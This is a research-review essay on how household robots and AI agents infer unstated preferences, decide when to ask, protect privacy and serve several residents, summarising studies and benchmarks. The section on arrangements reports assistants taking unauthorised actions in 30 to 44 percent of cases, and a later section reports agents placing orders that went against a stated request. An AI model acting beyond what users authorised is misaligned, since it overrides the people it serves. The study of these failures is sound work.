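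Chen and colleagues' remedy is a separate ledger that records, for each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation shows this. Before an action with consequences, the assistant checks the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. With LangMem, this raised the share of pairs of accepted and ignored arrangements that assistants handled correctly from 17 to 36 percent for one language model and from 21 to 51 percent for another. The rate of unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 percent for the first model and from 44 to 8 percent for the second.

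The conversations were invented, and most of the models were small and inexpensive. Stronger reasoning seems to help when the model has the relevant information. When Chen and colleagues told one model explicitly which proposals the user had accepted, it handled 43 percent of pairs correctly without step-by-step reasoning and 73 percent with it.

In real conversations, it is also less clear whether someone has agreed to a proposal. In a large collection of chats with ChatGPT, users accepted 41 percent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't respond to another 24 percent. The assistants that Chen and colleagues tested treated these two cases much alike. If Paul says "and the bread goes in the freezer" after the robot suggests a place for the eggs, he may have agreed about the eggs, or he may not have been listening.

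### What a home's habits reveal

A record of where things go in a house also reveals a lot about the people who live there. Paul's locked medicine box suggests that someone takes medication and that a small child visits. His dinner times show when he is usually at home, and the contents of his fridge may indicate his religion or an illness. The CARESSES researchers also collected contact details of residents' relatives and monitored the sessions by audio and video for safety, with the residents' knowledge.

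The methods differ in how much of this information has to leave the house. Collaborative filtering needs a central collection of many people's habits, but Paul may not have to add his own. Abdo and colleagues found that once they had learned what the pairs of groceries have in common, they could work out a new user's preferences on an ordinary laptop in 10 to 20 milliseconds. The manufacturer could therefore send Paul's robot what it had learned from other people and let the robot work out his preferences at home. Somebody still has to supply the original data. In this study, paid volunteers supplied it by answering questions about groceries, not by having cameras in their kitchens.

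ContextSortLM sent each person's arrangements to a language model on another company's computers. Collin and Ayub give privacy as one reason for APOLLO's small local model, but they report how often APOLLO consults the language model, not how much information it sends. APOLLO referred only 23 percent of objects to the language model, but these were spread over 62 percent of scenes. Each request uses ContextSortLM's format, which includes past arrangements and the current contents of the shelves. In those scenes, an outside company might still learn much of what is in the cupboard, even if the request is about only one object.

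Running the language model at home would avoid this. Collin and Ayub ran one on their own hardware for their dataset, but it needed two H100 processors, which are made for data centres and cost far more than most households would spend on a robot. A cheaper option is to send the model less information. The robot could ask where people usually keep peanut butter without describing Paul's shelves, but the answer would then be only a population default.

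Some of the remedies for learning the wrong thing also conflict with privacy. To tell Paul's habits from its own mistakes, the robot has to record who moved the eggs and when. It has to keep part of the conversation to respect the limits of an agreement. But it can delete the video once it has written a one-line note of who moved the eggs and when.

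## When should an agent treat an omission as unresolved, and do current agents do so?

Some omissions remain unresolved however much a robot learns about Paul's habits. His past dinners don't show how many guests he has invited tonight, and a single egg in the fridge door doesn't show whether he has stopped using the bowl. By the rule derived earlier, the robot should ask when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the burden of asking. But it must first notice the gap, and recent tests suggest that current agents often don't.

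### Acting without choosing a value

The robot can ask, wait or leave the eggs on the counter. It can also put them in the fridge and tell Paul it did so, or leave everything the instruction doesn't mention as it found it.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a mathematical argument for reversible actions. It shows that if enough different wishes are possible and an agent cannot learn which one its principal has, every strategy risks losing at least half of the achievable value. This happens in particular when the agent has to make an irreversible decision early.

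For example, suppose the robot must cook the last piece of fish now, and Paul will eat it only fried or only steamed, but the robot doesn't know which. If the robot fries it with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q of the meal's value if Paul wanted it fried, and q if he wanted it steamed. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is half or more. If the fish can wait in the fridge until Paul comes home, the robot can ask him and lose nothing.

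Leaving things alone relies on a different assumption, that people have already arranged their surroundings the way they like them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a 2019 method that uses this assumption and rewards an agent for not disturbing those surroundings. The assumption is sensible in a kitchen Paul has used for years, but much less so on the morning after a party. It also gives no guidance about new objects, such as the shopping. And some things change by themselves. Frozen peas will thaw if the robot leaves them in the bag because nobody told it where they go.

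### Asking only about what could change the plan

A kitchen has thousands of features that Paul never mentions, so the robot needs a way to choose which ones to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed one in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch in a space with doors, boxes and a carpet, but doesn't say which of these it may disturb.

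Zhang and colleagues start from the strict rule that an agent should change only the features the user has explicitly permitted it to change. The agent's baseline is therefore the best plan without side effects. It may then ask whether certain side effects are acceptable, and it chooses which question to ask by comparing regrets.

Regret is the difference between the plan the robot follows and the best plan it could have followed if it had known the user's wishes. As *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) defines it, the maximum regret of a choice x is

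MR(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)],

where the maximum covers every alternative x′ and every set of wishes u that the user might have. The best choice is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slow detour to the switch has no side effects and is worth 4 to the user. Moving a box would make the trip worth 7, and crossing the carpet would make it worth 10, but in each case only if the user doesn't mind. The robot may ask one question.

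| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6 (takes the detour, but the carpet was allowed) |
| "May I move the box?" | Gets 7, could have had 10 | Gets 4, could have had 10 | 6 |
| "May I cross the carpet?" | Gets 10, the best possible | Gets 4, could have had 7 | 3 |

The robot should ask about the carpet, but it never needs to ask about a vase in the corner, because no useful plan would move the vase.

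This kind of selection can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In a simulation in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the program started with 50 unknown quantities. It asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about a few that had a large effect. It found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions. That is still far more than Paul would answer while someone unpacks his shopping.

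In a shorter paper on their work, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang and colleagues report that their method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best earlier shortcut. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot has no plan whose side effects are all known to be safe. The robot then asks about as few side effects as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

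Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, which is an advantage when the robot has no idea how many people mind footprints on the carpet. The drawback is that the robot can't use an estimate when it has one. Even if it knew that 99 percent of people didn't mind, it would still plan for the worst answer and might ask everyone.

The method also needs a complete list of the features that a plan could change. A robot working from a map of rooms and boxes can have such a list, but a language-model agent that books restaurants usually doesn't, so it can overlook a decision.

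### Do agents notice what they cannot know?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated iPhone. All 130 tasks come from one invented user, Jordan Avery, whose phone records 3,051 past events in 26 apps. Jordan might write "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant is the usual one, but not what time Jordan wants to eat tomorrow or with how many people.

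The history settles some of the omitted details in the test, and only Jordan knows the rest. In 58.5 percent of the tasks, at least one omitted detail is known only to Jordan. The agents received the whole history and could send questions to a language model that played Jordan and answered only what they asked. They were instructed to use the history first, and to ask when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it with confidence.

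| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks entirely right | Details in the history: right | Details only Jordan knew: right | Details only Jordan knew: asked about | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
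| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best agent completed 91.6 percent of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in fewer than half of the tasks. All seven agents did worse on details that only Jordan knew, and none asked about more than 44 percent of them. They also wasted between a quarter and two fifths of their requests on things that were irrelevant, already asked about, or available in the history.

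The agents knew how to ask. When they did send a question, it was nearly always clear and answerable. Ning and colleagues went through the failures of two agents by hand and found two ways in which they missed a question they should have asked:

- In a silent default, the agent never treats the detail as open. Jordan asked for a round trip for "a few days coming up", and the agent left the dates that the app had already filled in.
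- In a silent guess, the agent sees the gap and fills it anyway. Jordan wanted a ride with friends, and the agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car with one seat too few. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking and then talked itself into a guess.

Knowing more about the user doesn't fix an agent's failure to ask about missing details, and may make it worse. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the history, it got much better at details the history could settle. But it also asked about fewer of the details that only Jordan knew, down from 33.6 to 21.2 percent. A robot that has worked for Paul for a year might likewise stop asking how many people are coming to dinner because it has seen so many dinners.

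Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in tasks where the option Jordan usually preferred was unavailable. They seem more likely to ask when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when a detail is missing. Paul's kitchen has no such obstacle, since eggs fit in the fridge.

#### Making the agent ask first

Ning and colleagues then required two agents, before acting, to go through the request and the history, list what they couldn't settle, and ask about it.

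| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks entirely right | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Details only Jordan knew: right | 41.5% → 82.0% | 29.4% → 65.0% |
| Details only Jordan knew: asked about | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |

So the agents can find most of the gaps if something makes them look, but then Jordan has to answer more unnecessary questions.

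We can estimate whether the extra step is worthwhile by comparing the added requests with the added successes. The number of requests per task is the average number of details that only Jordan knows (0.89), multiplied by the share of them the agent asks about and divided by the share of its requests that were necessary. For Claude Sonnet 5, requests per task rise from about 0.4 to 1.8 and successes per task rise by 0.146, which is about ten extra requests for each additional success. For Qwen3.8-27B, it is about eight. The extra step is therefore worthwhile if a failed task bothers Jordan more than answering ten questions does. With the invented penalties used earlier for the eggs, 10 for a mistake and 1 for a question, the benefit and the burden would be roughly equal.

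#### Presets that are usually wrong

Where possible, the people who prepared the tasks chose answers that differ from the app's default value. For example, if a booking app defaults to a table for two, Jordan will usually want a different number of seats. Otherwise, an agent that never considered the number of guests could pass by luck.

This makes the test good at detecting whether an agent notices a gap, but it also penalises guessing more heavily than everyday use would. App makers presumably choose a preset because many people want it. If six in ten real dinner bookings were for two, an agent that left the preset at two would be right 60 percent of the time, but in this test it would nearly always be wrong. The 47.7 percent therefore does not show that Claude Opus 5 would fail half of an average person's requests. It is more informative about requests from people whose wishes differ from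 the preset, as Paul's do.

The agents got some of these details right without asking. Kimi K3, for example, asked about 16 percent of them but got 39 percent right.

The test has other limitations. It simulates only one person, Jordan, who was instructed not to volunteer the number of guests when asked about the time, though a real person might. Claude Sonnet 5 both played Jordan and graded the agents, but its grading seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with 95.7 percent of its verdicts.

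### Is it enough to state the assumption?

An agent that states its assumption and carries on saves the user from answering a question and still lets them object. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how often research agents do this. These agents search the web and write long, cited answers to complex questions.

To find out what people omit, Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent over two weeks and then had to rewrite. In 176 cases, the first version lacked information that the final one included. The researchers had left out limits such as a place or period in 45 percent of these cases, technical terms in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer in 33 percent. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. The table shows how three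 agents reacted when all of this information was missing, with the range across the benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Answers to the incomplete questions scored 26 to 65 percent lower on meeting the original need than answers to the complete questions. Where Wen and colleagues could check the citations, they were about as accurate as those for the complete questions. To a reader, a well-sourced report on the wrong question therefore looks just like a good one. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

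The omissions didn't always matter. When Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease, the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. Removing preferences about the answer, such as a request for a comparison, usually did less damage than removing limits or technical terms. If a research agent can ask only one question, it should probably ask about the subject rather than the format.

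In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption made the answers worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may miss a gap mainly when it is small and easy to fill, and notice it when the question is really unclear.

The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it, because nobody in the test could read it and reply. That benefit shrinks as the agent does more work before the user sees the assumption. A user who finds a wrong assumption in the third paragraph of a long report has already waited for the whole report and has to request another. If the agent mentions where it put the eggs, the user can correct that much more easily.

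### Whose silence means the usual thing?

The usual place suits Ruth but often doesn't suit Paul, so a robot that worked in both homes should learn to use the usual place when Ruth doesn't specify one and to ask when Paul doesn't.

*When Contextual Inference Fails*, which found that language models fill gaps unprompted, also tests whether they can learn which of two speakers' omissions can be reliably filled from context. A model builds coloured towers from written instructions. Some instructions, such as "stack two blocks", leave out a colour or a height, and the natural reading is that the new tower matches the previous one in that respect. This reading is always correct for a speaker called Pia, but it is correct in only 4 of 12 such instructions for a speaker called Lisa. After each tower, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

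In the first experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, they were less confident with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. On complete instructions, all three were equally confident with both speakers. At least two of the models had therefore learned, to some extent, that they could rely on what Lisa said but not on what she left out.

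In the second experiment, models could ask one question per tower. They gained 10 points for a correct tower, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A mistake is 20 points worse than a success, so by the earlier inequality a model should guess only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right (1 − 5/20). Once it knows the speakers, it should always ask Lisa a question and never ask Pia one.

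| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction, and GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing. Asking too little lost more points than asking too much. Gemini lost about 59 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. A model that applied the natural reading to all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions would lose 40 points, whereas asking every time would earn 60, a difference of 100.

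People adapted somewhat better in an earlier version of the task, even though nobody answered their questions. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so in 37.1 percent of Lisa's trials and 27.5 percent of Pia's. The models may have done worse because they misunderstood how the speakers differed. Afterwards, all of them said that Pia was easier to follow, but they thought that Lisa left out more information. Both speakers actually left out the same amount, and they differed in whether the usual reading was right.

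These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But in iPrefBench, a newer model also recognised doubt without acting on it, as it considered asking and then guessed.

### Training an assistant to ask better questions

If telling agents to ask produces too many unnecessary questions, training may help them choose when to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. In the egg example, this is (1 − p)L, which the earlier rule compares with the burden of asking.

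An assistant can't calculate this for an open-ended request, so the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate it by practice:

1. They took a very detailed description of a photograph, hid up to 15 of its details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image.
2. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description.
3. The assistant wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was the share of hidden details that it had recovered.

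Training improved the model's questions but not its guesses about missing details. When the models could ask a patient simulated user one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained model 13.6 percent.

The researchers then tried both versions with 76 people, in 456 sessions. Each person saw a picture, described it to the assistant, and answered its questions for as long as they liked. People answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The trained assistant's questions also moved the description about twice as far toward the original as the untrained assistant's did. However, its questions were about 21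 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total.

This assistant learned what to ask but not when. In the sessions with people, it asked a question at every turn until the person decided to stop. In simulations where it could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The participants could also look up every answer in the picture.

### When a question doesn't help

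Even a good question takes up the user's time. In the same study, people had had enough after answering a median of three questions, although the assistant was prepared to ask 15. An agent that asks about trivial matters first may not get an answer about the medicines.

Encouraging agents to consider asking questions can also stop them from finishing tasks. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five language models on shopping and travel booking, with and without an instruction to decide before every step whether to raise a doubt with the user. The instruction made little difference for the stronger models. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7 to 22.5 percent. The extra step in iPrefBench worked better, perhaps because it made the agent search for gaps only once, at the start.

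A more basic objection is that the user may not have an answer yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use a distinction from economics to describe when this happens:

- People can state some preferences straight away, such as a price limit.
- They recognise others only when they see examples, such as the neckline they like on a sweater.
- For a third group they need an explanation, because they don't know what the difference between two fabrics means for them.

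Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Nobody could answer all ten questions without help. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples they had asked for, and in 75 percent of cases after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of things that people know about themselves.

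They then built a simulated shop in which the user forms such preferences only if the agent shows or explains the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but when it had to draw them out over five turns of conversation, the user ended up with the right item 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models tested tended to explain technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 asked the most pointless questions, and a fifth of them asked users to confirm something they had already said. Replacing the agents' item descriptions with complete ones was enough to raise GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36 to 46 percent, so part of the remedy is to give users more information and ask fewer questions.

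ACCORD has a similar category for preferences that a user forms only on learning that an option exists. Someone buying running shoes may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions them. Under ordinary prompting, the models in the shopping tasks satisfied these preferences 9 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 80 percent for firm preferences that the user would have stated if asked.

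The simulated users in both studies followed rules written by the researchers. Shopping also favours the argument, because people often buy things they know little about. Paul has had a preference about his eggs for years, so the robot can ask him. He may have no preference about a casserole dish that his parents have just given him. If the robot asks which cupboard it should go in, he will probably say he doesn't know. The robot would do better to put the dish on the open shelf, tell him that it also fits under the oven, and see whether he moves it.

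## Whose defaults apply when several people share a home?

Suppose Ruth moves in with Paul and they share a robot. Ruth still wants eggs in the fridge, and Paul still wants them in his bowl. Ruth tells the robot, "Put the shopping away and set the table for the Tesfayes." The Tesfayes are friends of Paul's who eat with their right hands from one large plate, so they need neither Ruth's forks nor Paul's chopsticks.

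Even a robot that knew everyone's habits perfectly would have to decide whose to follow. Three separate questions bear on this:

- Who gave the instruction? Ruth did, so the robot should interpret the words as she uses them.
- Whose belongings or comfort does it affect? The eggs matter to both residents and the table mostly to the guests. Any tablets in the shopping matter to the toddler who visits, whoever bought them.
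- What has the household already settled? Before Ruth arrived, the egg bowl was a household convention. Now it is only Paul's habit, unless Ruth has accepted it.

Contract law's order of evidence doesn't help here, because it is used to interpret agreements, and Ruth and Paul have never made one about eggs.

### Pooled data that fits nobody

If the robot treats the household as a single user and learns from everything either resident does, it can produce an arrangement that neither wants. Suppose Ruth keeps tea and mugs beside the kettle, while Paul keeps both in the sideboard. If Ruth usually puts away the tea and Paul usually empties the dishwasher, the robot could learn to keep the tea beside the kettle and the mugs in the sideboard.

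| Object | Beside the kettle | In the sideboard | Most frequent place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 14 times (Ruth) | 6 times (Paul) | Beside the kettle |
| Mugs | 6 times (Ruth) | 14 times (Paul) | In the sideboard |

A robot that uses the most frequent place for each object will separate the tea from the mugs, though both residents always keep them together. More observations wouldn't correct this if the residents keep dividing the chores the same way. If the robot records who put each thing away, it can recognise two sensible arrangements, but it still has to choose between them. The counts don't help, because they show who does which chore and not who cares more about the result.

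### Five possible rules

Each obvious rule works in some cases and fails in others. Some of the cases below are set in the home of Paul's mother, who has her own robot and a paid carer.

| Rule | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the speaker's default | Ruth asks for a cup of tea and gets it the way she drinks it | The carer says "put her things away", and the robot uses the places that are usual in the carer's own home |
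| Follow the affected person's default | The carer asks for the bed to be made, and the robot uses the two pillows that Paul's mother likes | Paul asks the robot to give the toddler a snack, and the toddler would want chocolate |
| Follow the household convention | A guest offers to clear up, and the robot puts the plates in their usual cupboard | Ruth has just moved in, and every settled habit in the kitchen is Paul's |
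| Take a vote or an average | Ruth likes the living room at 21 degrees and Paul at 19, and both are comfortable at 20 | Three people would like peanuts in the sauce, and the fourth, a guest, is allergic |
| Ask both residents | The robot asks where eggs should go from now on | Paul asks the robot to put away a present he has bought for Ruth |

The carer may give instructions, but that doesn't make her habits the standard in someone else's home. But she might know things the robot doesn't. If she says the tablets must go out of reach because Paul's mother took a double dose last week, the robot should move them, even if they have always been on the bedside table.

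When two residents disagree, a vote between them is tied. Following the household convention would settle the tie in favour of whoever lived there first, and Ruth's silence during her first weeks is poor evidence that she agrees.

One reasonable way to combine the rules starts with safety. If a wrong guess could injure someone, the robot takes the cautious option. Otherwise, for a person's own food, room or belongings, it follows that person's default, or a parent's judgment if the person is a small child. For shared things, it follows conventions that all current residents have accepted. If there are none, it asks the residents once and remembers the answer. The speaker's default then applies mainly to things that concern only the speaker.

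On Saturday, the robot would lock up the tablets and leave the eggs on the counter until it could ask both residents. It would set the table the way the Tesfayes eat. Ruth gave the instruction, but Paul knows how they eat, so the robot should ask him.

### How families share connected devices

Families were sharing "smart home" devices, such as lights, locks and thermostats controlled by phone or voice, long before anyone could buy a household robot. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) observed that residents who were good with technology had more access to the devices, knew more about what the devices were doing and could restrict other people's use. They also recorded disagreements over the thermostat. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) found that households commonly divide into "pilot users", who set up the devices, and "passenger users",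 who don't.

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested whether formal rules would help. They gave seven households an app that could restrict a device to certain people or to people nearby. After about a month, only one household still had any restrictions. Its roommates had each reserved control of their own bedroom light, and none of them had ever tried to switch another's. Participants' most common reason for not using restrictions was that they trusted each other and relied on the household's usual ways of doing things.

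An agent that looked for this household's rules in the app's settings would therefore have found almost none, and it could have misread the few it did find. One woman gave her husband the access level meant for children because he had accidentally paired some devices several times. An agent might conclude that his wishes count for less, which she probably didn't mean.

The participants had volunteered after seeing advertisements aimed at people interested in smart homes, and Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied households that got along. Agreement may be harder to reach in other households. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) points out that when unrelated people share a home, every resident counts as a main user, which makes negotiation trickier.

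Families can divide control unevenly too. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed parents and children about their energy use. Fathers more often configured the technology, mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed, and children, who had little control, negotiated or resisted. A robot that took the programmed settings as the household convention would learn mostly from fathers. It might turn off the air conditioning at two in the morning, as scheduled, while a child was still awake in the heat.

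In interviews for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), one adult complained that when everyone asks at once, the assistant "always answers my wife first". A child said the assistant listened only to their father when the family was planning a film night.

### When each resident teaches the robot

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that helps a person without knowing at first what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot watches each person act, estimates what each one wants, and does what is best for the group. The designer decides what "best" means, for example the largest total benefit or the best result for whoever is worst off.

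A single principal benefits from showing the robot what they really want, but one of several principals may gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ruth wants the room at 21 degrees and Paul wants it at 19. They set the thermostat on alternate evenings for a while, and then the robot keeps it at the average of their settings. If both are honest, that is 20 degrees. If Paul sets it to 17 on his evenings, the average is 19. His own evenings are then 2 degrees too cold for him, but every later evening is 1 degree better. If discomfort is proportional to the difference in temperature, he gains overall once the later evenings number more than twice the evenings he spent teaching the robot. If Ruth responds by choosing 23, the average returns to 20, and both have been uncomfortable on their own evenings without changing the result.

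In Fickinger and colleagues' model, a person's total benefit is

α × (benefit while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (benefit from what the robot does later).

When α is small enough, a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard applies. If the robot's method involves no chance and each person has a best way to behave whatever the others do, the method must either let one person decide or limit the robot to two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues prove that longer demonstrations, which make α larger, make dishonesty less worthwhile. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), describes a method that gets around Gibbard's result. People first do some of the work themselves, for their own benefit, and the robot then acts to maximise their total benefit. Nobody has sole control, more than two outcomes are possible, and honesty is still everyone's best strategy.

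Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. Suppose Ruth values keeping eggs in the fridge at 0.55 and in a cool pantry at 0.45, while Paul values the bowl at 0.55 and the pantry at 0.45. Each values the other's favourite at zero. The pantry's combined value is therefore 0.90, compared with 0.55 for the fridge or the bowl. But Ruth always uses the fridge and Paul always uses the bowl, so the robot will never see anyone put eggs in the pantry.

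As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose carrying out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people also have to reveal their second and third choices. In a kitchen, it would be easier to ask Ruth and Paul what else they would accept.

The theory assumes that people care only about their own benefit, which is too pessimistic for most homes. Paul is unlikely to fake a habit to get his way about eggs, though he might do so over the thermostat.

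### Can current models serve several people?

Developers train language models mostly for one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that chat software normally has a single "user" role for everything people write, and that training usually reduces people's preferences to one score. They gave 26 models requests from several employees of an organisation, along with each employee's level of authority. When requests conflicted, the models were supposed to follow the employee with more authority. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 percent of the instructions correctly when the requests were compatible, but 86.8 percent when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 82.0 percent.

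Nobody in Ruth and Paul's kitchen has an official rank, and Yang and colleagues don't recommend a fixed ranking for real use. They think authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested models in homes, where each controlled a simulated robot through 750 short episodes. Different episodes call for different rules:

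- Margaret asks for "my usual bowl". Her husband Arthur has a usual bowl too, but the robot should bring hers, following the speaker's default.
- One resident has a cold and has asked for no air conditioning. Another asks the robot to turn it on in the room where the first is sitting. The robot should explain the conflict and suggest an alternative, such as cooling a different room.
- A house rule forbids using speakers after ten at night, and someone asks for the news at ten past eleven. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound.

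Every model did worst on the episodes that focused on dealing with several people. GPT-6 Astra passed 77 percent of these, compared with 83.5 percent overall, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71 percent, compared with 82 percent. Models had more trouble keeping track of what each person knew or believed than remembering facts about a person, with average pass rates of 66.1 percent and 87.4 percent across six models. Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, so the test leaves out conflicts that reasonable households would settle differently.

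Models are good at following stated household conventions, even unusual ones. One set of episodes follows a Korean family at Lunar New Year. Kim and colleagues reversed some of the family's rules so that, for example, the robot had to serve children before elders. Of the 57 cases that models had passed under the original rules, they passed 56 under the reversed ones.

Models were much worse at following general priorities in *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), a test with 8,000 household scenes in which values such as safety and privacy conflict. When ten models were told to prioritise a value they didn't normally favour, they chose the wrong action 80 percent of the time on average. The two studies tested different models, but the kind of instruction may also matter. Unlike "serve the children first", "put privacy first" leaves the model to work out what to do. Ruth and Paul would probably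 do better to give their robot specific rules.

A robot can also compare people's reasons instead of counting votes. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrate this with a carer who wants an older person to repeat a physical test and a patient who doesn't feel safe doing so. Each option starts with a score τ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for an option and subtracts those against it, which gives E. The option's final score is

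τ + (1 − τ) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and τ − τ × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

Suppose both options start at 0.5, the carer's reason for repeating the test has a strength of 0.6, and the patient's reason for stopping has a strength of 0.5. Repeating scores 0.505 and stopping scores 0.495, so the carer narrowly prevails. If the robot then sees the patient stumble and counts this as a reason of strength 0.4 against repeating, the scores become 0.459 and 0.541, and the robot stops the test. If the scores tie, the robot can ask.

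Everyone can see why the robot decided as it did, but the result depends on the strengths somebody chose. If the carer chooses them, the method may only make the carer's preference look impartial.

### One shared agent or one for each person?

Ruth and Paul could instead have separate assistants that negotiate with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves everyone with teams with one agent per person. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings, which covered 77 scenarios.

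In the setting closest to a home, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food together or book a restaurant or a place to stay. One person makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured this request about twice as often as a team of agents that could message each other. Teams that couldn't communicate rarely honoured it.

An agent often placed the order before reading its messages. The ordering agent had received the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents also frequently changed the order in ways that went against the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read everything, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1 percent of them, compared with 45.5 percent in a plain rerun. Putting one agent in charge of ordering made almost no difference.

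Separate agents sometimes do better than a single agent. In a setting where patients' agents compete for appointments at a full clinic, teams using Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 70.5 percent. Clearer instructions raised it to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

A shared food order resembles a household's weekly shopping in that there is one basket and one budget, and an agent in a hurry can easily overlook one person's modest request. But most homes have fewer people than the scenarios do, and those people have lived together long enough to develop conventions, which the scenarios don't include. The request was also explicit, whereas Paul wouldn't think to mention his eggs. If agents overlook a stated wish, they will probably do no better with an unstated one. The remaining two settings, in which agents share a computing budget or a queue for software changes, have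 little bearing on homes.

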